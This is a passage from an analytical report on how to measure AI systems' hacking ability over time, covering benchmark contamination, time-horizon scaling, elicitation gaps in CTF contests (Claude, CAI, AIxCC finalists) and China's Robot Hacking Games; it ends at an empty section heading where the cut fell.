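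The official yearly scores declined towards the end because the questions had become harder. Voorhees and Harman report in *Overview of the Seventh Text REtrieval Conference (TREC-7)* that the average question had 107 words in the first year, 16 in the fourth and 58 in the seventh. New material can also be easier. In *Looking at Limits and Tradeoffs*, Buckley (2005) found that the document collection TREC introduced in 2005 was considerably easier than an old one. He compared them using a tool that builds the best possible search from the known right answers.

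SMART was a single system, and its builders could study the old questions before making the next version. Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009), in *Has adhoc retrieval improved since 1994?*, used a broader set of references. They ran five public search systems, in 17 configurations, on nine TREC collections from 1994 to 2005, and compared the original entries with them. Neither the typical entries nor the best ones had improved overall in more than a decade of annual contests, which would probably have surprised the entrants. The finding need not contradict the SMART result, since much of SMART's improvement may have come before 1994.

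Rerunning old systems is a lot of work. When Biere and colleagues started collecting solvers in 2019, many download links were dead, and some authors had to search their old computers. The repairs came to almost 10,000 lines of patch files. Without repairs, the famous solver zChaff wrongly reports, after a tenth of a second, that a certain formula is solvable. Scores from unrepaired solvers would have reflected the age of the code as well as the ability of the solver.

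### New systems on old tasks and the programs of 2016

Running new systems on old tasks is usually easier, since it requires only the tasks and the old results. Researchers began to reuse the Cyber Grand Challenge programs almost at once. In 2016 members of Shellphish tested Driller, which combines fuzzing and symbolic execution, on 126 programs from the qualifying round. A fuzzer alone crashed 68 of them, and Driller crashed 77. In 2018 Peng, Shoshitaishvili and Payer tested a new fuzzer, T-Fuzz, on a larger set of the contest's programs. T-Fuzz found bugs in 166, Driller in 121 and AFL, a standard fuzzer, in 105.

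These comparisons work well because the old and new tools attempted the same programs under the same conditions. They became easier to make after Trail of Bits adapted the programs to run on ordinary operating systems instead of DECREE. But they cannot show how the 2018 tools would have ranked in the 2016 final, which tested more than the ability to find bugs.

For language models, contamination makes such results much harder to trust. The source code of the contest programs is public, and the same files typically contain both the flawed lines and the repaired ones, separated by a "PATCHED" label. A model that has seen these files in training could find a flaw by remembering it. AFL has no such memory, so comparing it with a language model would be biased towards the model. A high score on the 2016 programs is therefore only an upper limit on a new system's skill, although a low score would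 still be informative.

Researchers could estimate the effect of memory by changing the programs. They might rename the variables, alter the codes a program expects and move the flaw to another function, while keeping the difficulty as similar as they can. If a system does much worse on the altered versions, it was probably relying on memory. Lee and colleagues tried to estimate the same effect with less work by telling agents to ignore what they remembered, but this depended on the agents being able to comply.

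Contamination can also be indirect. SAT developers test their ideas on past contest problems, so a new solver has an advantage on old problems even though it contains none of the answers. Biere and colleagues tried to limit this by using problems from six editions over two decades, reasoning that nobody was likely to have tuned a 2022 solver for problems from 2002.

Old answer keys can have the opposite effect and penalise new systems. TREC's assessors mostly judged documents that the entrants of the time had found, so a later system might find a good document that nobody had marked as correct. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, had assessors judge what modern systems retrieved from a 1990s collection, and the new judgments hardly changed the systems' ranking. The problem may be greater for hacking contests.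 A modern system searching an old contest's code could find real flaws that the organisers never knew about, and an automatic scorer that checks only for planted flaws would give it no points for them.

### Human time as a common scale

The time people need to solve a task measures its difficulty independently of any AI system. Zhang, Perry and colleagues used the time from a task's release to its first solve in *Cybench*, a 2024 benchmark of 40 tasks from four human contests. These times ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours. Without hints, the best AI models of the time solved no task with a first-solve time above 11 minutes, but most attempts at the tasks up to that limit succeeded. Human solve time therefore predicted well which tasks were hard for AI, at least then.

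METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, turned this idea into a scale of ability in 2025. Its researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, then run an AI agent on the same tasks and fit a curve showing how its chance of success falls as the human time rises. The human time at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's time horizon. In symbols,

P(solve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × (log₂ h − log₂ t))),

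where t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply the curve falls. This is close to the Rasch model, with log₂ h as the ability and log₂ t as the difficulty. The main difference is that people's times fix the difficulty in advance, so there is no need for shared tasks or a reference system.

Suppose an agent has a time horizon of one hour and b is 0.7. It has a 50% chance of solving a task that takes people an hour, 80% for one that takes 15 minutes, and 20% for one that takes four hours. If next year's agent has a 50% chance of solving two-hour tasks, the time horizon has doubled, even if that year's contest has entirely new tasks.

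This method requires data on how long skilled people worked on each task, but most contests record only when a team submitted the flag. A team that solves a task ten hours after the start may have worked on it for all ten hours or for only twenty minutes. Organisers would have to log when someone starts and stops working on a task. They would also have to record the people who gave up, because otherwise the hardest tasks would have no human time, or only the time of the one team that happened to succeed.

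Another weakness of first solve times is that they depend on how many teams play. Cybench drew on one contest with 4,493 teams and another with 831. If each team had a one in a thousand chance of solving a task within ten minutes, the chance that at least one team would do so would be 56% in the smaller contest and 99% in the larger one. The same task would therefore tend to look easier in the larger contest. The median time of a fixed group, such as the teams ranked 6th to 50th, would be more stable.

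The people whose solve times are used must also work without AI. If picoCTF's hard tasks were as hard in 2026 as before, the drop in first solve times would have cut the measured time horizon of an agent that could barely solve them from 40 minutes to 5, even though the agent had not changed. Petrov and Volkov could still estimate time horizons from human results at two contests in 2025, but anyone repeating this now would need a contest that can enforce a ban on AI, or would have to pay people to solve the tasks under supervision.

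### When the link breaks

All of these methods need tasks that some systems solve and others do not. If a system solves 36 of 36 equally hard tasks, the Rasch model can only give a minimum for its ability. That ability is probably at least 2.4 units above the difficulty of the tasks, but it could be 3 or 30. Anchors that every leading system solves are therefore useless for measuring further growth, so organisers should add harder ones while the old anchors still work. A reference system that solves nothing is also useless for detecting that a later set is harder. ColabFold scored 0.05 on the 2024 antibody targets, so its score could hardly fall further on a harder set.

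A reference system can also fail for reasons unrelated to the tasks. In the worked example, suppose the year 2 tasks were as hard as before, but the reference solved only 27% because the organisers had changed the format for submitting flags. The calculation would still show that the best system's lead had doubled. Mayhem had similar trouble with mislabelled network data at DEF CON in 2016. The organisers can check for such faults by running the reference on some of its old tasks with the new equipment. If it no longer gets its old score, they need to repair the reference before using it for anything else.

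The reference system may be unable to attempt some tasks. ColabFold could not handle proteins bound to DNA or RNA, and some complexes were too large for the computer's memory, so the assessors compared the editions on 59 of 74 single-protein units and 37 of 40 complexes. Leaving tasks out is better than counting them as failures, but the comparison then covers only the kinds of task that an old system could attempt, which in hacking may be the least interesting.

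Linking fails most seriously when a contest changes the kind of skill it tests. The Rasch model gives each task one difficulty, the same for every system. Suppose the reference were the plain fuzzer that found 30 of the AIxCC final's 40 C flaws but only 4 of its 23 Java flaws. If a contest switched from the C flaws to the Java flaws, it would appear to become about 2.7 units harder. The difficulty might hardly change for a system that finds flaws by reading code, and that system's lead over the fuzzer would then grow by more than two units even though the system had not improved.

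CASP went through a change like this. Its assessors traditionally measured a protein's difficulty by how closely it resembled proteins with known structures, as *Assessing the utility of CASP14 models for molecular replacement* explains. This scale worked for years, while entrants mostly copied from related proteins, but it stopped working when the field made its largest advance, with AlphaFold2. One of AlphaFold2's best results, by the measure used in that paper, was on a protein whose closest known relative shared only 9.8% of its sequence. By 2024, Yuan and colleagues found no significant link between the availability of a known relative and the quality of the predictions.

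Organisers can reduce the risk of a misleading correction for difficulty by running the same reference systems each year and choosing systems of different kinds, such as a fuzzer, a simple agent with an open model and a more elaborate agent. If all their scores fall by a similar amount on the new tasks, a single correction is reasonable. If the fuzzer's score falls much more than the agents' scores, the organisers should report separate trends for different kinds of task.

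## How prizes, budgets and effort shape the score

Linking corrects for changes in the tasks but doesn't measure how hard entrants tried. If a team scores higher with the same model because it wrote better tools, the increase still matters, since attackers can use better tools too. But anyone who credits the increase to the model will misjudge what the next model can do.

### Scores as lower bounds

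A contest score shows what one entrant got out of a system on one occasion. With better prompts, more money or a second attempt, the same system might do more. Its score is therefore a lower bound on its ability:

score = ability − shortfall,

where the shortfall is zero or more. Nobody can observe the shortfall directly. It comes to light only when someone gets a higher score from the same model.

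Tests have understated AI models' hacking ability often enough to worry evaluators. According to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*, an early benchmark had suggested that AI models were weak at attacks on computer memory, until Google's Project Naptime changed the set-up and reached 100%. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that outsiders have reportedly used scaffolds to reveal greater hacking ability in some models than pre-release testing had found.

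A contest score is a lower bound on an AI system's ability only if the system solved the challenges itself. If a person supplied the key idea, or the agent found the flag posted on a website, the score can overstate the system's ability.

Contests can give a reliable minimum for ability each year without giving a reliable minimum for how much it grew between years. Suppose the best system solves 30% of the tasks one year and 50% of equally hard tasks the next. The first system might have solved 50% with a more skilled team operating it, so ability may not have grown at all.

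### What $7,500 in prizes bought

In March 2025, Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research tested whether prizes could reduce the shortfall. They opened AI tracks at two contests on the Hack The Box platform and offered about $7,500 in bounties. The first contest, AI vs Humans, had 20 tasks in cryptography and reverse engineering, which the contest calendar CTFtime lists as "Very Easy to Medium". The second, Cyber Apocalypse, had 62 tasks of many kinds.

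The first contest doesn't show that the organisers needed to offer outsiders prize money to get a higher score. The best outside teams solved five more tasks than the organisers' older agent, but the organisers' own Claude Code agent did just as well as those teams.

Cyber Apocalypse gives better evidence for the value of outside help. The organisers' own Claude Code agent solved only 5 tasks there, while CAI, an agent from the Spanish security company Alias Robotics, solved 20. Even 20 was probably low, because the company stopped CAI early. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025), the company's account of its contests, reports that CAI ran for three of the 72 hours available.

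Petrov and Volkov also estimated the agents' time horizon at about one hour of work for a median human participant. The Decoder reports 78 minutes from Cyber Apocalypse, measured against the top 1% of human teams. The two figures compare the agents with different groups of people, so they are not a range for one quantity. Both are lower bounds. If the estimate counted every task CAI never reached as a failure, a full run might have given a longer horizon.

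The prizes paid for very little of the work. CAI's builders won $750 as the best AI team in the first contest, or about $1.50 an hour for the roughly 500 hours they had spent on their agent. Another team, Imperturbable, also solved 19 tasks after spending only 17 hours adapting existing agents. CAI's extra work may have made it faster than Imperturbable, since it got its last flag half an hour before the next AI team.

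### Twentieth out of how many?

The best AI team in AI vs Humans placed in the top 5% or the top 13%, depending on whether the count includes teams that scored no points. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) ranks it 20th of 403 registered teams, which is the top 5%, and Petrov and Volkov's summary rounds the field to 400. Only 158 of the registered teams scored, and 20th of 158 is the top 13%. Anthropic, which entered Claude, gives 161 teams, while Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues give 163 and rank CAI 21st.

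Hack The Box sometimes gives the larger number, 403 human teams, and Kearns and colleagues repeat it in their study of picoCTF, although most of those teams never solved a task. The smaller number is the better comparison, because a team that registered but did not play is not evidence of what people can do. The number of AI teams also varies by source. Hack The Box says five of eight solved 19 tasks, while The Decoder says four of seven did.

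A single task also decided the rank. Hack The Box reports that 19 human teams solved all 20 tasks, so an AI team that solved 19 could finish no higher than 20th, however fast it was. CAI was sixth after three hours, when its builders paused it. Solving the one remaining task in that time could have placed it far higher. The number of tasks solved, along with their difficulty, is a more stable measure than rank.

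### Claude's seven entries in 2025

In *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025), Anthropic is unusually open about what went wrong, which makes the paper useful for studying elicitation. Two of the seven contests the paper covers were rounds of the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), in which student teams protect a network against live attackers.

| Contest | Result | Conditions that affected it |
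|---|---|---|
| CCDC qualifier, February | 10th of 28 | Outdated tool, but fewer attacks than on human teams |
| picoCTF, March | 297th of 10,460, 32 of 41 tasks | Researcher at first copied tasks into a chat window |
| AI vs Humans, March | 30th of 161, 19 of 20 tasks | Started 32 minutes late |
| CCDC regional, March | 6th of 9 | Locked out of one server, but no physical devices to defend |
| PlaidCTF, April | No tasks solved | None reported |
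| DEF CON qualifier, April | No tasks solved | None reported |
| Airbnb's contest, June | 39th of about 180, 15 of 30 tasks | None reported |

Claude's first CTF entry was almost accidental. Keane Lucas, a member of Anthropic's security testing team, told Axios (*Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers*, 2025) that he was in a hotel when he realised picoCTF had started and wondered whether Claude could do some of the tasks. Claude progressed most slowly when a researcher typed in the details and discussed them with it. It scored much faster with access to Kali Linux, a free operating system that comes with standard hacking tools. The remaining tasks differed between periods, so this was not a controlled test, but any human player would have had the same tools.

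Claude started late at AI vs Humans, which lowered its overall placing. Anthropic estimates that with a punctual start it would also have come first among the eight AI teams instead of fourth. A ranking of AI systems from this contest would therefore place Claude behind three rivals for a reason unrelated to its ability.

At the February qualifier, Anthropic's staff accidentally gave Claude an old version of the tool it used to run commands. They gave it a better one for the regional round, where it managed a network of several machines and kept services running through some attacks that did more damage to the human teams. But its rank fell from the top 36% to the top 67% because it faced a smaller, stronger field.

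One server in the regional round displayed a text animation of an aquarium at login. The animation filled up the limited amount of text that Claude could handle at once, so the system passed a summary of the session to a fresh copy of Claude, which lost track of the attempt to log on. An engineer could probably have fixed this by blocking the animation. Claude lost a whole server to a failure that had little to do with its knowledge of security.

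Other results look more like limits of the model. In Airbnb's contest, Claude solved 13 tasks in the first hour and was in fourth place, then solved only two more over the next two days. More time with the same set-up clearly helped little, though a different scaffold might have helped. At PlaidCTF, Claude solved nothing, but neither did about 70% of the teams that entered, so its score did not distinguish it from most of the human field. A score of zero also provides no information as a lower bound on ability.

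### What has changed since

By November 2025, AI was solving tasks at contests of that standard. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 solved ten tasks across three top-tier events. Include Security passes on a report that by December agents could apparently solve the cryptography tasks at hxp, another very hard contest, on their own. In April 2026 the company still thought that most tasks at such events were beyond AI working alone. These contests and their tasks differed from the ones where Claude scored zero, so the results don't give a rate of improvement, but they do show that Claude's scores were out of date within months.

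The effort needed to do well at ordinary contests has also dropped. Veria Labs' *CTF Agent* describes an agent that the company built in a weekend and used to win the 2026 BSidesSF contest, solving all 52 tasks. The company's founders come from a top American CTF team, so they can do more in a weekend than most people. Still, a year earlier CAI's builders had spent about 500 hours on an agent that missed one of 20 fairly easy tasks.

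Scores jumped between 2025 and 2026 partly because of better models and partly because of general coding agents that anyone can use. In 2025, a contest score depended heavily on whether the entrant had a good scaffold. By 2026, even a casual player could come close to the maximum at a contest like BSidesSF, so scores on tasks of that difficulty fell little short of what the models could do. The gap could still be large on the hardest tasks, where a special tool or a better plan might decide whether an agent makes any progress.

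### A vendor's first places

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues claim that CAI took first place at multiple events in 2025 and that AI has effectively solved Jeopardy contests. Their table shows only one first place in a contest's final standings.

| Contest | Best rank during the contest | Final rank |
|---|---|---|
| AI vs Humans | 6th | 21st |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 22nd | 859th |
| Dragos OT CTF | 1st | 6th |
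| UWSP Pointer Overflow | 14th | 21st |
| NeuroGrid, AI teams | 1st | 1st |

The company attributes the gap between the columns to planned pauses. This is a fair explanation for Cyber Apocalypse, where CAI ran for only three hours, but less convincing for the Dragos contest on industrial control systems. There, CAI last scored after 20.3 hours, and its builders paused it at 24. It had solved all but two tasks, one of which nobody solved. The other was worth 1,000 points, exactly how far CAI finished behind the leading teams. CAI had already tried that task and failed, so more running time might not have helped it catch up.

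The paper also says that CAI reached 10,000 points at Dragos 37% faster than elite human teams. That figure compares CAI's points per hour with the average of five human teams. One of those teams took more than 20 hours to reach 10,000 points, though it finished the contest ahead of CAI. Without that team, CAI's advantage is about 18%. Against the fastest human team, it is 3%, or ten minutes.

CAI entered UWSP Pointer Overflow on day 51 of 64. The paper projects that it would have reached the maximum score after about 80 hours. This projection extrapolates from CAI's average rate, but CAI solved 44 tasks in its first eight and a half hours and only 14 in the rest of its 60-hour run, so it was probably running out of tasks it could solve.

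CAI won NeuroGrid's AI side with 41 of 45 flags. The paper gives the field as 155 teams, but only 120 AI teams attempted a task, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. The company describes a $50,000 top prize, but 0ca, who built the agent that came fifth, describes $50,000 in AI credits for the top three teams.

The paper's results section reports that CAI reached 10,517 points in 64 minutes, while 0ca's AI agent needed over 24 hours. The discussion section wrongly attributes those 24 hours to human teams and uses them as evidence that CAI is 20 times as fast as people.

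Alias Robotics sells access to alias1, the model behind CAI, and the paper promotes it as a way to cut the cost of a billion tokens from $5,940 to $119. Customers pay a flat subscription for alias1, so the calculation treats its tokens as practically free and counts only the cost of those that go to Anthropic's more expensive Claude Opus 4.5. The 98% saving therefore excludes the subscription price, although the subscription may well be good value.

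None of this casts doubt on the solved tasks. Palisade's account of the two March contests also lists CAI as a leading AI entrant, and the final ranks in the company's table are much less flattering than its summary. A vendor's commercial interest even helps elicitation, because a company that wants publicity will work far harder than a $750 prize would justify. The risk is that it reports selectively, although Anthropic, which also has a commercial interest, published two contests in which its model solved nothing. People tracking AI should use the final number of solved tasks as a lower bound and ignore peak ranks, which any fast starter can reach.

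### Where the AIxCC finalists put their effort

Entrants put their effort into whatever earns points. Zhang and colleagues report how much of the $50,000 for AI models and $85,000 for cloud computing each team used in the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge.

| System | AI credits used | Cloud computing used |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $29,400 (59%) | $73,900 (87%) |
| Trail of Bits | $21,100 (42%) | $18,500 (22%) |
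| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | $12,200 (24%) | $63,200 (74%) |
| Theori | $11,500 (23%) | $20,300 (24%) |
| Shellphish | $2,900 (6%) | $54,900 (65%) |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $1,100 (2%) | $38,700 (46%) |
| Lacrosse | $600 (1%) | $7,100 (8%) |

About $271,000 of the $350,000 in AI credits went unspent, partly because systems crashed and partly because teams chose to spend less. Trail of Bits avoided the most powerful reasoning models because it believed that cheaper ones would be good enough if it split the work into small steps. 42-b3yond-6ug mainly used fuzzing and gave language models minor jobs, such as writing starting inputs for the fuzzers. It was still one of the best systems at finding flaws, so low spending on AI does not imply a weak system.

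The final therefore showed what seven teams did with $79,000 of AI models, not what they could have done with the full $350,000. Whether spending the rest would have uncovered many more flaws is unknown, but someone could find out by running the published systems again with instructions to keep trying until the money is gone, as an attacker with credits left over would.

Few teams tried open models, whose weights anyone can download. Two trained their own versions, and only one used them in the final. Zhang and colleagues explain that training was expensive and uncertain, while prompting commercial models was predictable and the teams had free credits for them. The choice was sensible for the teams, but it leaves little evidence about open models for anyone tracking danger. That evidence matters because nobody can recall a model that an attacker has downloaded, whereas a company can cut off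 an attacker who uses its commercial model. Zhang and colleagues suggest a separate track for open models, which would help provide this evidence.

The scoring gave more points for repairing flaws than for proving that they existed, which also shaped the systems. Only 29% of the seven systems' points came from such proofs. Team Atlanta built eight patching agents, and three teams designed their systems to submit some patches even for flaws the systems could not trigger.

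Shellphish held back each patch for at least an hour while its system looked for the smallest set of patches that would cover all the known crashes. In a 12-hour task, waiting an hour lowered each patch's score by a quarter of a point, while surplus patches counted as errors and could reduce the score for the whole task. Waiting was therefore reasonable in this contest, but attackers face no equivalent trade-off. The same people would have built different systems for a contest that awarded points for working exploits.

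Large prizes made caution even more valuable. The top three prizes were $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million (Trail of Bits, 2025). Second and third place were 8.7 points apart, so each of those points was worth about $170,000. A penalty for inaccurate submissions dropped Theori to third and cost the team $1.5 million. A team that remembers this will probably build a more careful system next time, which could raise its score without improving its ability to find flaws.

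### The best of seven and the best of forty-two

The winning score also depends on how many teams enter. If team skill follows a normal distribution and each contest draws its teams at random, we can calculate how much better the winner of a larger contest will tend to be.

With skill in standard deviations from the average, let φ(x) be the height of the curve at x and Φ(x) the share of teams below x. For a team of skill x to be the best of n, the other n − 1 teams must all be below x, which has probability Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n teams could be the best, so the expected skill of the winner is

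E(best of n) = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

taken over all values of x.

| Number of teams | Expected skill of the best, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|
| 7 | 1.35 |
| 42 | 2.18 |
| 120 | 2.57 |
| 958 | 3.23 |

If scores average 100 with a standard deviation of 20, the best of seven teams should score about 127 and the best of 42 about 144. If a contest grew from seven teams to 42, its top score would therefore rise by about 13% even if AI had made no progress.

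The last two rows are the numbers of active AI-assisted and human-only teams at NeuroGrid. Because there were more human-only teams, the best of them would be expected to finish about two thirds of a standard deviation ahead of the best AI-assisted team even if the two groups were equally good. Its win is therefore weak evidence of a ceiling on AI.

The table does not apply directly to AIxCC because DARPA did not choose at random when it cut the field from 42 teams to seven. If the semifinal had picked the best seven perfectly, the strongest of the 42 would still have been in the final, at 2.18 standard deviations above the original average, and the average finalist would have been at about 1.5. The semifinal was an imperfect test, so the true figures were probably lower.

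Skill among real contest entrants is also unlikely to follow a bell curve. A few professional teams may be far ahead of everyone else. The top score would then depend on how many serious entrants join, and a thousand extra beginners would hardly change it.

A contest with more teams gives a better lower bound on what the models can do, because someone is more likely to find a good way to use them. However, its top score is harder to compare with those of earlier contests. To compare a contest of 42 teams with an earlier one of seven, organisers can repeatedly draw seven of the 42 at random and average the best score from each draw. They should also publish the uncorrected top score, because the best attacker will not be a random draw. No calculation of this kind can correct for strong teams that stay away.

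### Who stays away, and what a bounty can buy

Petrov and Volkov invited nine startups to their AI tracks, and none accepted. A company that sells an AI hacking tool has good reason to decline, since losing to a group of students would be bad publicity and winning might reveal how the product works. The risk of revealing this is greater when entrants must publish their code, as DARPA required. This requirement makes the results far more useful to researchers, but it may lead a company whose code is its main asset to stay out or hold back its best work. DARPA could offset this with millions of dollars in prizes, but a prize fund of a few thousand dollars is too small to do so.

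AI developers have another reason to hold back. Their strongest models may be unreleased, and entering one publicly would show competitors what it can do. Results from public contests will therefore tend to lag behind the most capable systems. Developers can also enter quietly, as Anthropic did for months before it published its results. A company that disliked its results could say nothing, and outsiders would then see only the successes.

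Petrov and Volkov reply that bounties are a practical and timely way to learn what AI can do and should complement in-house testing. The cost supports their view. At an assumed $100 an hour, the 517 hours that CAI's builders and Imperturbable put in would have cost over $50,000, while prizes for all the teams came to $7,500. The organisers also got hundreds of human teams to compare the agents with. Even if they spent several times the prize money on running the AI tracks, that would have been very good value.

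Palisade's contest was good value because the entrants bore most of the cost. Alias Robotics got publicity for a product, and others presumably took part out of curiosity or for fun. Governments can also use pressure instead of money, as in China, where contests have had small prizes. Organisers cannot count on such motives every year, and if they fade, scores could fall even as the models improve. DARPA's top three prizes totalled $8.5 million, more than a thousand times Palisade's whole pool, yet entrants still left most of the AI credits unused.

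*GPT-5 at CTFs* recommends that governments set up teams to test frontier systems directly and continuously. Such a team can keep its effort steady from year to year, and a developer may trust it with an unreleased model. But a small team can run out of ideas, as the result at Cyber Apocalypse suggests. Organisers with a small bounty could sensibly publish the team's best score on a released model, list the tasks left unsolved, and pay outsiders only for solving those. If nobody claims the bounty, the organisers lose little, but they still can't conclude that the model is incapable of the tasks.

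## China's Robot Hacking Games and what outsiders can see of them

DARPA held its Cyber Grand Challenge only once, but China copied the format a year later and had held at least seven Robot Hacking Games by 2021. The "robots" are cyber reasoning systems. A series that long could have shown how quickly automatic hacking improved between DARPA's two contests, but outsiders can't get a trend from it because the organisers kept changing the contest and little more than the winners' names became public.

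### From Las Vegas to Wuhan

Chinese policymakers had followed DARPA's contest since 2014, according to Cary. Mayhem, the machine that won it, had briefly led two of the 14 human teams at DEF CON. One of the policymakers, Xu Guibao, a senior manager at a government think tank, called this the "AlphaGo incident in the field of cybersecurity", after the Google DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. The comparison overstated Mayhem's performance, since it finished last at DEF CON. In 2017 Xu published an influential article urging China to speed up its work on robots that attack, defend and repair, and the first Games opened in Wuhan that September.

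The organisers tried to recreate DARPA's event, down to the coloured lights on the teams' server racks. The structure and scoring differed, but the machines again had to find, exploit and patch flaws. Nineteen of the 22 teams were Chinese, and the others came from the United States, Russia and Ukraine. The National University of Defense Technology, an academy of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), won.

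Cary writes that the university beat a finalist from the Cyber Grand Challenge. This win is very weak evidence about which country was ahead a year after the Challenge, because we don't know what the tasks were or how good the opponent's system was. The finalist was apparently the American team, from the University of California, Riverside, but that team played under a new name, and Cary's evidence about who led it is a researcher's CV. The team may have brought its 2016 system, an improved version or something else.

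### One name, several contests

Cary counts at least seven Games by September 2021, or at least a dozen including preliminary rounds. Three of them show how much the contest changed.

| Contest | Supervised or run by | Known about the format |
|---|---|---|
| International Robot Hacking Games, 2017 | Ministry of State Security's 13th Bureau, Cyberspace Administration, Ministry of Education | 22 teams, three of them foreign |
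| Third Qiangwang Cup, 2019 | Cyberspace Administration, PLA Information Engineering University | For college students |
| Zongheng Cup, 2021 | Laboratory under the PLA's Equipment Development Department | Added games that mixed people and machines |

Intelligence or military bodies were involved in the Games from the start. The 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, supervised the first three. The bureau looks after the security of government systems, but some of its regional offices also help run hacking operations. Cary finds its motive unclear because the Ministry of Education supervised those Games alongside it. The bodies that took over were clearly military. The PLA Information Engineering University belonged to the part of the armed forces responsible for hacking, and the Equipment Development Department oversees weapons development.

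In the mixed games at the Zongheng Cup, teams of two people supported by an automatic system played capture the flag against each other. Their scores measure the combined performance of the people and the system, as did the score of Shellphish's mixed team at DEF CON in 2016, so they can't be compared with the score of a machine playing alone.

The Games are therefore better understood as several contests under one name. They tested the same broad set of skills and had the same host, Beijing Integrity Technology, a company that owns the format as intellectual property. But the supervisors and some of the rules changed, and foreign teams did not take part after 2017. There is no public sign that the organisers reused tasks or kept a reference system, so even a full set of scores might not reveal a trend.

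The host company, Integrity Tech, may be in a better position. It also supplies cyber ranges, the simulated networks on which contests take place. Cary and Benincasa (2024) point out in *Capture the (red) flag*, a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that these ranges collect and store data on participants' performance. In its annual report, 永信至诚's *2024 年年度报告* (2025), the company advertises a testing product that can package a whole test and replay it later. If it still has the old tasks and records, Integrity Tech could run new machines on the 2017 tasks, much as Biere and colleagues did with SAT solvers.

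We don't know whether the company has ever done this. A key aim of the first Games was to train and select people, and Cary mentions no plan to track progress. Repeating the Games gave China results it could compare over time, but it may never have done so.

### Small prizes and political pressure

Cary reports that winners of the Games received about $50,000, compared with $250,000 at private contests and the $2 million that Mayhem won. In the United States, $50,000 would not pay for even one researcher to work on such a system. The low prizes were deliberate. In 2018 the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, issued a notice banning hacking contests from using large prizes to attract entrants.

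Political pressure partly substituted for money as an incentive to enter. In 2014 President Xi Jinping called for China to become a "cyber powerhouse", and later government plans listed automatic discovery of flaws among the technologies to develop. Communist Party committees inside universities and companies could encourage their organisations to enter. Cary argues that an organisation able to work on the technology could not refuse without falling out of step with the party.

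Individuals had other rewards. Cary and Benincasa cite a 2023 white paper, produced under Ministry of Education guidance, in which 75% of colleges said they gave money to students who excelled in hacking contests. Some contests also feed a national talent database or a state talent programme.

Pressuring an organisation to enter a contest doesn't ensure that it will try hard. An unnamed source told Cary that a Chinese team in 2017 simply copied code published by an entrant in DARPA's contest. The team didn't win. If several teams did the same, a field of 22 would have tested far fewer than 22 ideas. However, a military university with salaried staff could spend years on a system without needing a prize. Prize size is therefore a poor guide to effort in China, and the Chinese teams' budgets, unlike those of the AIxCC finalists, have not been published.

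The ban on large prizes also had exceptions. The 2024 Matrix Cup, which two Chinese security companies organised, offered $2.75 million in prizes, more than 90% of it for finding flaws in products, including Western ones. Such flaws are valuable because a government can use them against real targets, whereas beating other machines on prepared tasks gives the sponsor nothing it can use that way.

### Rebuilding the record from outside

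Cary pieced together an account of the Games largely from Chinese-language notices, many of them from the entrants. The listed sources include Zhejiang University's announcement of a third prize in 2017, the National University of Defense Technology's announcement of its win, and the security company Qi An Xin's announcement of its victory in 2021. Organisations rarely announce low placings, so a record built this way contains many winners and few scores and is nearly useless for judging how good the typical entrant was.

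Published accounts disagree even on whether the Chinese entrants used machine learning. Cary states that the machines in both DARPA's contest and the Chinese Games followed prescribed reasoning methods, and that none used machine learning. A few months later the security expert Bruce Schneier (2022), in an essay also called *Robot Hacking Games*, wrote that most of the Chinese entrants were "certainly" using modern machine learning by then. Schneier relied on Cary's report for what he knew about the Games and gave no other evidence for this claim. Both statements could be true if the entrants had changed their methods very recently, but Schneier was probably guessing from developments elsewhere in AI.

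Schneier predicted in 2016 that machines would routinely beat people at hacking contests within about a decade. Five years later, he did not know whether the prediction was on track. The PLA presumably decided how much anyone learned about the Chinese contests.

Cary and Benincasa widened the search to all Chinese hacking contests and found 129 since 2004, of which 54 recur every year. They compare this to several overlapping national college sports leagues, each sponsored by its own ministry. Most of the yearly contests attract between a few hundred and 2,000 people. The largest, the Ministry of Public Security's Wangding Cup, has drawn more than 35,000 in a year.

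These figures are rough counts of participation. Someone who enters three years in a row counts three times. Where a source gave only the number of teams, Cary and Benincasa assumed four people in each, and they filled in missing years with the average of the other years. The tracker is good evidence that China trains many hackers, but it doesn't measure how skilled they or their machines are.

The list also omits the Zongheng Cup, which Cary had described three years earlier. Only one contest on the list has "robot" in its name, the 2017 event in Wuhan, though the Qiangwang Cup's 2019 entry mentions an AI challenge. One reason is that later Games took place inside larger events. The Wangding Cup, for example, includes a Robot Hacking Game for automatic systems, but its name doesn't show this. Anyone who counted robot contests by their titles would wrongly conclude that China had nearly stopped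 holding them.

Outsiders can still learn about most of the yearly contests, because players post write-ups of the tasks, and the tracker links to many of these. Some contests also admit foreign players, who can see the tasks and the scoreboard for themselves. The XCTF League, China's largest, drew 2,987 teams to its qualifying rounds in 2024, and both Chinese and foreign teams reached its final.

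About 200 students from 29 universities entered the Zhujian Cup at the end of 2023. They had to pass a political background check and sign a secrecy pledge, and nobody has publicly described the tasks. The pledge also required them to delete the data they acquired and remove any backdoors they had left in the target. Ordinary contests don't need such a pledge because they take place on a closed range. Cary and Benincasa suspect that the students may have attacked a real intelligence target, but stress that they have no conclusive proof. If they are right, the contest tested skill under more realistic conditions than any other described so far, and its results are among the least likely to become public.

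### Pwn2Own and the Tianfu Cup

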